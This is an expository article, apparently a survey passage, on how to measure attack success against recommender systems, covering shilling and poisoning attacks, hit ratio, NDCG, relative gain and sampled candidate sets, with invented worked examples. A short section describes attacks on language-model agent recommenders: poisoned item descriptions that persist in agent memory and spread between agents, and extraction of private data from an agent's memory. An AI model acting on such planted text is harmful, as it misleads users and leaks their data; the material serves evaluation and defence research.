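# Metrics for evaluating the adversarial robustness of recommender systems

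## How recommenders are attacked and what robustness means

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large collection, such as films, products, songs or posts, to show to a particular person. It learns from people's behaviour, so people can manipulate it by behaving dishonestly. A publisher can open fifty accounts and use them to praise its own book. A seller can reword a product description so that a language model ranks the product higher. Adversarial robustness is a recommender's ability to withstand such deliberate interference. Papers often express it as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack opportunities that ended as the attacker wanted. Two papers can use that name for quite different quantities, partly because of how recommenders work.

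### From a table to a ranked list

Recommenders usually start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and the system has to predict their values. Collaborative filtering does this by inferring one person's taste from the behaviour of other people, and it needs no information about the items themselves. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the approach to the 1990s. Tapestry, an email filter from Xerox PARC, used other readers' opinions to sort messages. In 1994, the GroupLens system automated the idea for news by finding a reader's like-minded "neighbours" and recommending what they had rated highly.

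The cells may hold explicit feedback, such as one to five stars, or implicit feedback, which is traces of behaviour such as a view or a purchase. Research now concentrates on implicit feedback, where the table usually contains only ones and gaps. A gap can mean that the person disliked the item or never came across it. An attacker's fake account can give a rival's product one star on a rating site, but it has no direct way to express dislike where only purchases are recorded.

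Matrix factorisation is an alternative to using neighbours to fill the gaps. It fits a short list of numbers to each user and each item, so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list entry by entry and adding up the results comes close to the value in each known cell. The same calculation gives a score for every empty cell.

However the scores are computed, the system sorts the items by score and shows only the K highest, called the top-K list. An item ranked K+1 is not shown, no matter how high its score is.

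Running the best model over the whole catalogue every time somebody opens a page would take too much computation, so large platforms split the work. A fast retrieval stage reduces the catalogue to a candidate set, and a more computationally demanding ranking stage puts the candidates in order. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), retrieval is meant to maximise recall, since ranking can filter out irrelevant items later. *PI2I* (2026), a paper on industrial retrieval, adds a pre-ranking step between the two. In the experiments of *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026), the second stage receives only 20 to 200 items. The feed of the platform X also separates these stages, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. One component supplies candidate posts from the accounts a user follows, and a model derived from xAI's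 Grok predicts the user's reactions from past actions such as likes, replies and blocks.

An attacker's item must therefore get through both retrieval and ranking. A flattering description cannot help a product that retrieval has already dropped, and an experiment that skips retrieval tests only the ranking stage.

### Recommenders made of language-model agents

Some newer systems replace part of this machinery with agents, which are language models that play a role over many steps and keep a memory. *AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gave every user and every item an agent whose memory is a passage of ordinary English. A user agent's memory describes the user's tastes, and an item agent's memory describes the item and the people who tend to like it.

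The agents learn by replaying real behaviour. The system shows a user agent two items, only one of which the real person chose, and asks it to pick. To make the test harder, the wrong item is a popular one and is listed first. In the paper's example, the user agent's memory mentions guitar rock and dance pop, and it picks a Prince compilation over AC/DC's *Highway to Hell*, which the real listener chose. The system tells the user agent that it erred, and the agent rewrites its memory to favour classic rock and drop pop. The agent for *Highway to Hell* also rewrites its description to include the kind of listener the album suits. The next user agent that meets the album reads the new description, so one listener's taste can influence another agent's choice, much as in collaborative filtering. The agents learn only by rewriting this text, and the language model itself never changes.

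Agent-based recommenders also take other forms. *From Atom to Community* (2026) distinguishes agents that produce recommendations, agents that ask users what they want in conversation, and agents that simulate users or items. In *When Memory Takes Gradients* (2026), the agent judges a platform's candidates on a user's behalf. Part of its memory consists of trained vectors, because a text can name only a few neighbours at a time. Much of this work uses persistent memory, though, and whatever gets into that memory can keep influencing recommendations.

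### What attackers want and when they act

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, named the basic aims of attackers. A push attack tries to get a target item recommended more often, and a nuke attack tries to get it recommended less often. An attacker may also want to damage the recommender as a whole, so that people stop trusting it. To illustrate the motive for push attacks, Lam and Riedl cite Sony Pictures, which admitted in 2001 to promoting new films with quotations from made-up critics.

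*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that general degradation tends to suit a rival platform, while pushing and nuking suit individual vendors. Real aims can be more complicated. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) describes an attacker who wants both to make her book appear and to make her competitors' books disappear, but only for readers interested in the subject. If her book enters the list alongside all its rivals, counting its appearances would class the attack as a success, even though she may not care about that result.

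In recommenders that use agents, attackers may also aim to extract private data. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who extract personal details from a user agent's memory by talking to it. Such an attack can succeed completely without changing anyone's recommendations.

Attacks also differ in when they affect the recommender. Poisoning adds or alters data the recommender learns from, for instance through fake accounts. Wang, Yu and colleagues write it as one optimisation inside another. The attacker picks a set of false data, and the recommender, called the victim model, trains on the genuine and false data together. The attacker then measures how well the attack worked on the trained model and adjusts the false data. Since outsiders can rarely retrain the real system, they often test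 their attacks on a substitute, called the surrogate model.

Test-time manipulation changes the inputs a trained model uses to rank items, not the model itself. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of small malicious edits to an item's description, to which recommenders that rely on text are especially vulnerable. In a system without memory, restoring the old description should end the effect. Poisoning is slower to take effect, and it is harder to undo because the model has already learned from the false data.

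Agent-based systems blur this distinction. Hu and colleagues describe how a poisoned item description can stay in a user agent's memory, influence its later choices and spread to other agents when they exchange opinions. The effect lasts even though no model is retrained.

### One fake account

In an example with invented numbers, four people have rated some or all of five films from one to five stars. Ana has not seen films D or E, and her page has room for one recommendation, so K is 1. The system compares her with each other user by computing the Pearson correlation over the films both have rated. The correlation is close to 1 if their ratings rise and fall together and close to −1 if they move in opposite directions. The system then copies the ratings of the most similar user.

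| | A | B | C | D | E | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.945 |
| Carla | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.839 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.189 |
| *Fake account* | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.996 |

Without the last row, Ben is Ana's nearest neighbour, and the system shows her D because it predicts she would give D 4 stars and E 1. Someone with a stake in E then adds the fake account in that row. The account resembles Ana slightly more than Ben does, so it replaces him as her nearest neighbour. The predictions change to 3 stars for D and 5 for E, and the system shows Ana E instead.

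The attack depends on the ratings for A, B and C, because an account that rated only E would share no films with Ana and would have no influence on her list. The textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* explain that creating many accounts that praise the target is not enough against neighbour-based recommenders, because the profiles also have to be in the neighbourhoods of many users.

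Now suppose that the system averages the ratings of the *two* nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity. Before the attack, those neighbours are Ben and Dan, and the predicted ratings are 3.8 for D and 1.2 for E. After it, they are the fake account and Ben, and the predictions are 3.5 for D and 3.1 for E. The target has gained almost two stars, but Ana still sees D. Changing one setting of the recommender has made the same attack fail.

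A second copy of the fake account would turn it back again. In a similar example, Burke and colleagues have an attacker, Eve, add five profiles to a table with eight genuine users. Two of the three users most similar to her victim, Alice, are then fake, so consulting three neighbours instead of one does not protect Alice.

### Robustness as a relation

In the 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues define robustness as the ability to give consistent and reliable recommendations under perturbation and uncertainty, which includes accidental noise and shifts in the data as well as attacks. The definition needs to be more precise for attacks, because a recommender is supposed to change when people add ratings. One that showed everybody the same fixed list would be perfectly stable but of little use. Burke and colleagues therefore look at the change in performance that an attack causes rather than performance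 itself.

Robustness in this sense is a relation between a system, an attacker with a budget, and a measured change in the recommendations. The budget limits what the attacker may alter, for example fake accounts as a percentage of genuine users. A claim of robustness has no definite content unless it specifies all three. In Ana's example, the system that consults two neighbours withstands one fake account but not two when the measure is her top-1 list. When the measure is predicted stars, it does not really withstand even one.

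Michael O'Mahony, Neil Hurley and Guénolé Silvestre began publishing on attacks on recommender systems in 2002. They showed that an attacker who knows certain statistics about the ratings can mount a successful attack, and in *Recommender Systems* (2005) they found that the attacker needs very little of this knowledge. Their early measures compared the system's performance before and after an attack and tracked the predicted ratings of the attacked item.

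Lam and Riedl objected that people see lists, so a higher predicted rating for the item in place 500 makes no difference to a user who looks only at the top ten. They took about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and chose 22 target films, from obscure to very popular. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who rated every film in the system. They used a list length of 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

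They ran the same attacks against two collaborative filtering algorithms, using the same data, fake accounts and target films. One algorithm compares users with each other, as in Ana's example, and the other compares items by the ratings they receive. In the push attack with 100 fake users who rated the other films near those films' averages, the average number of target films in users' top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5 on the user-based algorithm, an increase of 1918%, and from 0.24 to about 0.5 on the item-based one, an increase of 117%. Quoting either percentage alone as the strength of the attack would be misleading, and the experiment varied only a few of the conditions that affect the result.

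The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Ana is the only one of the four users who has not yet rated E, so the fake account that works on her succeeds in one case out of one if only users who have not rated E are counted, or one out of four if every genuine user is counted. With two neighbours, the rate is zero. If Ana's page had room for two films, E would have been on it before the attack, so counting only after the attack would credit the attacker with a success he did not cause.

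Hu and colleagues also report an attack success rate, but for attacks that spread content from agent to agent, they define it as the share of honest agents whose memory contains the planted material, as judged by a language model. This measure does not use recommendation lists. In their main experiments, the attacker controls a quarter of all user agents and a quarter of all item agents, whereas Lam and Riedl's 100 fake users amount to about 1.3% of the genuine ones. A 40% success rate in one setup would be barely comparable to the same rate in the other.

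Even within Hu and colleagues' own system, the rate varied with the number of items each user agent handled per round and the number of users who shared each item, and it varied differently for user agents and item agents. Some attacks that spread quickly at first did not end at a higher rate than slower ones. Hu and colleagues therefore report the rate for each round, separately for user agents and item agents.

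## Measuring what an attack changed

An attack must raise a film's score enough to put it in the top K places before it appears on a user's page. Researchers may measure the film's score, its rank, or whether it appears on the page, and the same attack can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

In the invented example below, a site has 200 films and shows each user ten, so K is 10. It has ten users, none of whom has seen film A or film B. An attacker pushes A in one experiment, and another attacker pushes B in a separate one. The table gives each film's place in each user's full ranking before and after the attack, and the number of stars the attack adds to the predicted rating.

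| User | A before | A after | A, stars added | B before | B after | B, stars added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 24 | 1.5 | 11 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 162 | 31 | 1.4 | 12 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 148 | 19 | 1.7 | 14 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 171 | 42 | 1.4 | 11 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 155 | 27 | 1.5 | 13 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 180 | 55 | 1.2 | 9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 139 | 15 | 1.8 | 12 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 166 | 36 | 1.5 | 28 | 25 | 0.1 |
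| 9 | 158 | 30 | 1.5 | 40 | 37 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 171 | 41 | 1.5 | 50 | 45 | 0.1 |

The attack on film A adds 1.5 stars on average, but still nobody sees the film. The attack on film B adds 0.1 stars, and the number of people who see it rises from one to seven.

The next table shows the usual measures for both films. In the formulas, r is the target's predicted rating for one user, rank is its place in that user's full ranking, HR is the target hit ratio, and a prime (′) marks a value after the attack. Each average is over the ten users.

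| Measure | Formula | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction shift | average of r′ − r | 1.5 stars | 0.1 stars |
| Average rank | average of rank | 160 → 32 | 20 → 16 |
| Target hit ratio at 10 | users with rank ≤ 10, divided by users counted | 0% → 0% | 10% → 70% |
| Target NDCG at 10 | average of 1 / log₂(rank + 1), with 0 beyond rank 10 | 0 → 0 | 0.030 → 0.235 |
| Reciprocal rank at 10 | average of 1 / rank, with 0 beyond rank 10 | 0 → 0 | 0.011 → 0.103 |
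| Absolute gain | HR′ − HR | 0 points | 60 points |
| Relative gain | (HR′ − HR) / HR | undefined | 600% |

### Scores and ranks

Prediction shift makes sense where a site displays its predicted ratings, and it detects effects too small to change any recommendation list. Film A supports Lam and Riedl's objection that raising an item's predicted rating does little if users still don't see the item. By contrast, Film B started so close behind the films on most users' pages that a rise of a tenth of a star was enough to move it onto those pages.

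The size of the prediction shift also depends on the scale of the scores. A model trained on clicks may produce scores without a fixed unit, so multiplying them all by ten would make the shift ten times as large without changing any recommendation list. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists prediction shift as a robustness measure for models that predict ratings and gives a different measure for models that rank items.

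Average rank avoids the problem of units but, as film A shows, has the same problem with visibility. Changes deep in the ranking also dominate the average. A climb from 5,000th to 1,000th place for one user counts four times as much as a climb from 11th to first for a hundred users combined.

### Hits and their positions

The target hit ratio is the easiest measure to interpret, since it gives the share of people who would be shown the target item. *LoRec* (2024), a paper on defending recommenders against poisoning, uses it to measure an attack's success.

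The hit ratio's weakness is its sharp boundary at K. With K at 10, 11th place and 5,000th place both count as misses. Moving the boundary can reverse the conclusion, as it does in the example. If the site showed 40 films instead of ten, film A's hit ratio would rise from 0% to 70%, while film B's would stay at 90%. Published values of K vary considerably. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2019) used 10, while *LoRec* used 50 for the target but 10 for the ordinary quality of the recommendations. Under *LoRec*'s cutoffs, a target in 45th place counts as a success for the attacker, although a film the user wanted would get no credit there.

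First and tenth place count the same in a hit ratio. Target NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives the target a weight that falls with its position, from 1 in first place to 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. Reciprocal rank falls faster, to 0.5 in second place and 0.1 in tenth. Reciprocal rank also needs the cut-off at K. Without it, film A's average would rise more than fivefold even though no user is shown the film.

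Both measures combine how many people see the target with how prominently they see it. A target in ninth place for every user has an NDCG of 0.301, almost the same as the 0.300 of a target in first place for three users out of ten and absent for the rest. Reporting the hit ratio as well separates the two, because dividing NDCG by the hit ratio gives the average weight of a hit. In a *LoRec* experiment on Amazon video game reviews, a simple attack gave the targets a hit ratio of 0.889% and an NDCG of 0.242%, so the average hit had a weight of 0.27, about that of 12th place. With the paper's defence, the hit ratio fell to 0.068% and the average weight to about that of 18th place, so the remaining hits were also less prominent.

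Recent attack papers mostly use the hit ratio as their main metric. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) designs its attack to maximise the hit ratio, and leaves out an earlier attack on predicted ratings because platforms mainly show ranked lists. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the hit ratio at 20 with NDCG, reciprocal rank and average rank. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) reports the hit ratio at 50 before and after the attack, the relative gain, and two measures of ordinary recommendation quality.

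### Gains over the clean system

Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) proposed the incremental overall hit ratio in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*. It averages HR′ − HR over all the target items, where subtracting HR removes the people who would have seen the item anyway. If one attacker had pushed both films in the example, the result would be 30 percentage points, although neither film's hit ratio changed by that amount.

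*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) also counts how many targets gained any viewers. Some targets gained none when there were few fake users, but all of them gained some under every attack the paper tested once fake users equaled 5% of the genuine ones. The count doesn't measure the size of each gain, so a target that gains one viewer counts as much as one that gains thousands.

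Some authors report the hit ratio after an attack without subtracting the hit ratio before it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, explain that experimenters usually choose unpopular targets, whose hit ratio without an attack is close to zero, so the value after the attack is almost the same as the gain. In *LoRec*, for example, every target started at 0.000%. This shortcut fails for items that people already see. On MovieLens, Mao and colleagues' attack on a matrix factorisation model raised the target's hit ratio only from 5.4% to 6.5%.

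The sign of the gain matters too. Zhang and colleagues write the change in the target's metric as an absolute value, so a push attack that demotes the target looks like a success. Mao and colleagues observed such a demotion in one of their comparisons on MovieLens, where an older attack lowered the target's hit ratio from 5.8% to 5.4%.

Small gains should also be compared with the variation between clean runs. Mao and colleagues list a separate clean hit ratio for each attack budget, although the budget has no effect on a system without fake users. For one neural recommender on MovieLens, the two clean values are 6.4% and 7.0%. The attack with the smaller budget raised the hit ratio from 7.04% to 7.25%, which is weak evidence of any effect because the gain is about a third of the difference between the clean values.

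Relative gain divides the change by the clean value. It is useful to a seller who wants to know how many times more often an item appears, but it becomes unstable when the clean value is tiny. Xian and colleagues attacked 100 unpopular products one at a time by altering the numerical representations of their pictures and descriptions. On Amazon's sports products, the average hit ratio rose from 0.025% to 6.547%, a relative gain of 25,723%. With 35,598 users in the data, the average number of people shown a product rose from about nine to about 2,330. If the clean system had shown it to one person fewer, the relative gain would have been some 3,200 percentage points higher, though the attack would have achieved practically the same result.

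Relative gain is undefined when the baseline hit ratio is zero. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) reports increases of around 33 times for random targets and 580 times for unpopular ones on a video dataset. On a film dataset, the best competing attack had a hit ratio of zero for unpopular targets, so the paper could only give its own attack's hit ratio, 0.0042. Absolute and relative gain can also rank two attacks in opposite orders, so a report needs both, or the two hit ratios used to calculate them.

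### Which users to count

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) defines the hit ratio as the fraction of genuine users, which it calls "normal users", whose recommendation list contains the target item. Xian and colleagues also divide by all users. Yang and colleagues count only genuine users who have not yet interacted with the target item, and they use "normal users" for this smaller group.

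Counting only users who have not already bought or watched the target item makes sense for recommenders that never repeat such items, because they cannot recommend it to anyone else. Suppose the site in the example had ten more users, all of whom had already seen film B. The hit ratio would still rise from 10% to 70% among those who had not seen it, but from 5% to 35% among all twenty users. The relative gain is 600% either way, since the number of users cancels out. The choice hardly matters for Xian and colleagues, whose targets had only five interactions each, but it can halve the hit ratio for a popular film.

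Two papers from 2025 count the same group of users, though their formulas can seem to conflict if the reader overlooks a minus sign. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the denominator is the number of genuine users who have *not* interacted with the target. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI*, a survey by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), prints a formula in which U with the subscript "n,tar" stands for genuine users who *have* interacted with it. The formula subtracts this group from all genuine users, which leaves the users that Yang and colleagues count. The survey took the formula from *LoRec*, which contains the same subtraction.

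Other choices change the quantity being measured. In their 2019 experiments, Deldjoo and colleagues targeted one item for one user at a time, so they divided by the number of attacked user-item pairs. Mao and colleagues measured success within a chosen target group, either a random third of the users or one of ten clusters of users with similar histories. On Amazon's book data, their attack on a matrix factorisation model reached 1.14% of a cluster but 0.40% of a random third.

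Percentages this small are easier to judge as numbers of people. The non-zero hit ratios that Mao and colleagues report for clusters on the book data are all whole multiples of 0.0952%, which is consistent with a group of 1,050 people. If the group was that size, the attack reached twelve people (the 1.14%) with ten fake accounts and four people with five fake accounts.

When an attack has several target items, researchers also have to decide what counts as a hit. *LoRec* used five target items and averaged their hit ratios. *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Li, Di and Chen, 2022) also used five, but counted a user as a hit if at least one of them appeared. If each item reaches 10% of users, the average is 10%, but the share of users who see at least one can range from 10%, if the same users see all five, to 50%, if no user sees more than one. It would be 41% if the items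 appeared independently. Counting users this way partly explains why Li and colleagues' hit ratios are high even without an attack. On the smaller of their two MovieLens datasets, 36% of users already had at least one of the five items in their top 50.

### Who is behind the average

A hit ratio of 20% may mean that all users face the same moderate risk, or that one kind of user is highly vulnerable and the rest are safe. Deldjoo and colleagues examined this in 2019 by splitting users at the median number of ratings. They used MovieLens data (about a million ratings from 6,040 users) and a sample from the business review site Yelp (24,809 ratings from 5,135 users).

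They tried two ways of building fake profiles for a particular victim. In one, the attacker knows some of the victim's preferences, opens an account with the same preferences, and gives high ratings to whatever the system recommends to that account. In the other, the attacker knows which users resemble the victim and gives high ratings to the items popular among them. The table shows how often small attacks, with 2 to 50 fake profiles, put the target item in the victim's top ten, averaged over four recommenders.

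| Data | What the attacker knows | Less active users | More active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Victim's preferences | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Yelp | Similar users | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| MovieLens | Victim's preferences | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| MovieLens | Similar users | 42.0% | 25.6% |

More active users were more vulnerable on Yelp and less vulnerable on MovieLens. Deldjoo and colleagues suspect this is because the Yelp data is much sparser. They suggest that a less active Yelp user's profile is too thin for an attacker to imitate well, while active MovieLens users have neighbours with rich profiles, which an attacker needs many fake profiles to outweigh. Two datasets cannot settle this, because they differ in many ways besides sparsity. "More active" also means something different in each, since the average user has about five ratings in the Yelp sample and 166 in MovieLens.

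The size of the gap depends on the averaging method. Deldjoo and colleagues divide the hit ratio of more active users by that of less active users for each recommender and average the four results. For the first row of the table this gives 2.4, mostly because of one recommender whose hit ratio rose from 6.7% to 35%. Dividing the averages in the table gives only 1.5. The direction of the gap also varies. On MovieLens, one matrix factorisation model was slightly more vulnerable for active users in the small attacks.

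Li and colleagues found a different unevenness, which comes from the attacks themselves. They ran the existing RevAdv attack against a matrix factorisation model, with fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones. They called users "easy" if a randomly chosen target item ranked in the top third of the catalogue for them before the attack, and "difficult" if it ranked in the bottom third. RevAdv improves its fake profiles step by step. Difficult users had the greatest influence on each step, but their hit ratio at 50 barely changed.

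The formula that RevAdv maximises explains why. It converts each user's scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over all items, then sums the logarithm of the target's probability over all users. Raising the target's score slightly for one user increases that user's logarithm at a rate of 1 minus the probability. A user with a probability of 1% therefore has a weight of 0.99, and one with 60% a weight of only 0.4, so the attack gives the most weight to the users it is least likely to win over. Several other attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison maximise the sum of the target's scores, which is equivalent to maximising prediction shift. The attack on film A would score very well on that measure.

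Li and colleagues built an attack that gives more weight to users who are easier to influence and none to users who already have the target in their lists. It also favours users whom the fake profiles have influenced little so far. They added this preference because RevAdv's gains came mostly from one of three communities of similar users, while the hit ratios in the other two stayed about the same. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, with the same budget and matrix factorisation model, the best earlier attack raised the hit ratio at 10 from 9.0% to 10.4%, and the new one raised it to 12.2%. Testing the model only with earlier attacks would therefore have overestimated its robustness.

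Xian and colleagues found a related split in attacks on product pictures and descriptions. The users who most influenced the changes to the pictures were mostly different from those who most influenced the changes to the text. Tailoring the attack to either group produced larger gains than tailoring it to all users.

### Damage to the other recommendations

An attack can also make the rest of the list worse. An attacker who wants to discredit the whole system intends this damage, but for one promoting a single product it is a side effect, and probably an unwelcome one, because a visible drop in quality might expose the attack. Hong and colleagues describe unchanged overall performance as one sign of a stealthy attack, so a small loss of quality is not evidence that an attack was harmless.

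Researchers measure ordinary recommendation quality by hiding some of the items users actually chose and checking whether the system recommends them. Recall at K is the share of hidden items that appear in the top K. The ordinary hit ratio at K is usually the share of users with at least one hidden item in their top K, so it equals recall when each user has only one hidden item. Ordinary NDCG gives more weight to hidden items that rank higher. Higher values are better for these metrics but worse for the similarly named target measures.

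Zhang and colleagues express the damage as |M′ − M| / M, where M is any of these measures on clean data and M′ is the same measure after the attack. *LoRec* subtracts this value from 1 and calls the result recommendation consistency. A push attack barely affects either figure. If it inserts one item into every user's top ten and keeps the others in the same order, only the item in tenth place drops out, so recall falls only for users whose hidden item was in that place.

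The formula can also give zero when the lists have changed. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, two users each see three items. After the attack, the first user's list contains two suitable items instead of one, and the second user's contains one instead of two. The total number of suitable items is still three, so the measured change is zero, although the second user is worse off.

Comparing the lists directly avoids this. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either. In the example it is 0.5 for both users, so both lists changed, but it doesn't measure whether they got better or worse. Rank-biased overlap also accounts for order and gives more weight to the top of the lists. A third measure, Top Output, is the share of users whose first item after the attack was already in their list before it.

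Zhang and colleagues' own experiments on news recommendation show that the two kinds of measure can give very different results. After an attack on a recommender that predicts the next article from a user's reading history, ordinary NDCG at 20 had changed by only 2.5%. But Top Output at 50 was 61%, so for about four users in ten, the first recommendation was an article that had not been in their top 50 before. The attack may not have caused all of these changes, because retraining a model from a different random starting point can also rearrange its lists. The comparison therefore needs a second clean model as a control.

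The absolute value in the formula is a problem here too, because it treats gains and losses alike. In the same experiments, the NDCG of the recommender with *LoRec*'s defence rose from 6.52% on clean data to 6.72% after the attack, a measured change of 3.1%. This looks worse than the undefended system's 2.5%, which was a decline.

Xian and colleagues measure recall and NDCG on clean data, with and without their defence, to find out how much the defence reduces recommendation quality when nobody attacks. For one recommender on Amazon's baby products, the defence lowered recall at 10 from 5.03% to 4.76%. This comparison does not measure how much an attack on one product harms the recommendations of all the others.

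## How many items the target competes against

In the example of films A and B, each film competed with the other 199 films on the site. Many experiments rank the target against far fewer items, sometimes only nine. An attack can then show a high success rate even if the target wouldn't appear on any user's page when competing with every item on the site.

A full ranking orders all n items in the catalogue for a user, and the target's place in it is its full rank. For a sampled ranking, the experimenter draws m − 1 other items at random, adds the target, and has the recommender order only those m items, which form the candidate set. A live system also ranks a candidate set, but its retrieval stage picks items that seem to suit the user, so they are usually stronger competitors than random ones. (The number of items that each user agent handled per round in Hu and colleagues' experiments is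 a separate quantity.)

### From the full rank to a place among ten

If r is the target's full rank, r − 1 items score above it. The target reaches the top K of the candidate set when the experimenter happens to draw fewer than K of those items. Counting the possible draws gives the probability:

P(top K) = Σ C(r − 1, j) × C(n − r, m − 1 − j) / C(n − 1, m − 1), summed over j from 0 to K − 1

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the hypergeometric probability of drawing, without replacement, exactly j items that beat the target and m − 1 − j that do not.

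When m is much smaller than n, taking out a few items hardly changes the pool. Each draw then has practically the same chance, p = (r − 1) / (n − 1), of producing an item that beats the target, and the simpler binomial distribution is a good approximation:

P(top K) ≈ Σ C(m − 1, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)^(m − 1 − j), summed over the same j

For first place only the term with j = 0 remains, which is (1 − p)^(m − 1).

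If 1,000 items in a catalogue of 10,000 score above the target for every user, the target ranks 1,001st, so it appears in nobody's top ten and its full hit ratio at 10 is zero. Against nine random competitors, it comes first with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39 (the exact hypergeometric value is the same to three decimal places). Against 99 random competitors, it almost never comes first (0.9⁹⁹ is about 0.00003), but it reaches the top ten with probability 0.46.

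| Candidates (m) | Target in first place | Target in top 3 | Target in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 39% | 95% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 46% |
| 10,000 (all) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the rows describe the same target, recommender and attack. With ten or fewer candidates, the hit ratio at 10 is 100% for any target, because every candidate fits in the list.

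A useful baseline is K/m, the rate at which a random ordering would put the target in the top K of m candidates. This rate is 10% for first place among ten candidates and 20% for the top 20 of 100, but only 0.1% for the top ten of 10,000.

### When sampling reverses a comparison

Sampled metrics can inflate scores more for some systems than for others, which does more harm than inflating them all equally. Krichene and Rendle showed this in a 2020 paper, which they summarise in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* (2021). Their example has three recommenders, a catalogue of 10,000 items and five accuracy tests, each with one hidden item that the user chose.

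| Recommender | Places of the five hidden items | Hit ratio at 10, full ranking | Hit ratio at 10, 99 random competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 4,482, 8,437, 9,266 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 | 20% | 57% |

Only recommender C ever puts a chosen item on the user's page, yet the sampled test makes A look far better. Repeating the sampling does not help, because the averages over many draws are also in the wrong order. Krichene and Rendle also describe a MovieLens experiment in which the sampled measures would have ranked the worst of the real recommenders first.

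The order of recommenders can change several times as the sample grows. Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, tracked average precision, which equals reciprocal rank when there is only one hidden item. From best to worst, the order was A, C, B with fewer than 50 random competitors, A, B, C with about 200, and C, A, B with about 500. The hit ratio at 10 became reliable only with about 5,000 competitors, half the catalogue.

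With a single competitor, every measure that distinguishes first place from second ranks the systems in the same way, because each depends only on the chance that the hidden item beats a random one. This chance is known as AUC (area under the ROC curve). In Rendle's comparison, AUC is the only measure that sampling doesn't change on average. It gives a move from 101st to 100th place the same credit as a move from second to first. A small candidate set therefore makes a measure that emphasizes the top places behave more like AUC.

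According to *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023), Cañamares and Castells confirmed that sampled and full candidate sets rank systems differently, but found that the full set is not necessarily better. They agreed that a very small set can make a comparison less reliable.

### From accuracy to exposure

Krichene and Rendle's result concerns accuracy, so their hidden item is one the user wanted, not one an attacker wants to promote. Their argument still mostly applies to attacks.

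The same formulas apply whether or not the user likes the item, because they use only the item's full rank, n, m and K.

Changing the number of items the target competes against can reverse which of two attacks looks stronger. Suppose that, in a catalogue of 10,000 items, attack A lifts the target to 100th place for every user. Attack B lifts it to fifth place for 20% of users and leaves it in 5,000th place for the rest. When the full catalogue is ranked, A puts the target in nobody's top ten, while B puts it in the top ten for 20% of users. When the target is ranked against only nine randomly sampled items, A puts it in first place for 91% of users and B for only 20%. A platform that relied on the sampled test would prioritize defending against A, even though A never gets the target into a top-ten list.

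Subtracting the clean hit ratio does not fix this, because sampling can exaggerate or understate a gain depending on where in the ranking it occurs. When an attack moves the target from the middle of the catalogue to 1,001st place, its chance of coming first among ten rises from 0.2% to 39%, while its true exposure stays at zero. When an attack moves it from 1,001st place into the top ten, the sampled hit ratio rises by 61 percentage points, while the true hit ratio rises by 100.

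The formulas assume that the experimenter draws the competitors uniformly at random and that any two items keep the same order whatever else is in the list. A model that scores each item separately meets the second assumption. A language model that reads ten descriptions together may not, because its ordering of two items can depend on the other eight and on their order in the prompt. For such a model, a full rank may not exist, and the formulas only roughly indicate the results for a larger set. *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (2026) presents each set of eight candidates in four different orders, and cautions that its results describe eight-candidate ranking and mean something different from results on full-catalogue retrieval.

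Incomplete data on user preferences is less of a problem for full rankings in attack tests than in accuracy tests. A full ranking usually contains items that the user would have liked but never came across, and an accuracy test counts them as mistakes. An attack test avoids this error because it measures only whether the target was recommended, which can be observed directly.

### Corrections and the blind spot

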